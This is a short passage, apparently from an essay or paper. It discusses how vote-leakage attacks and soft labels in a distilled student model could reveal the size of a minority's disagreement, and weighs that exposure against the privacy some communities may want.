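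The vote-leakage results apply more directly to preferences, because the attack works whether or not a question has a right answer. Soft labels would also make it easier for anyone using the student to see a 60–40 split. Whether this is a problem depends on what the parties were promised. Some minorities may want the assistant to show that they disagree, while others, like the religious community in the earlier example, may have good reason to keep even the size of their dissent private.
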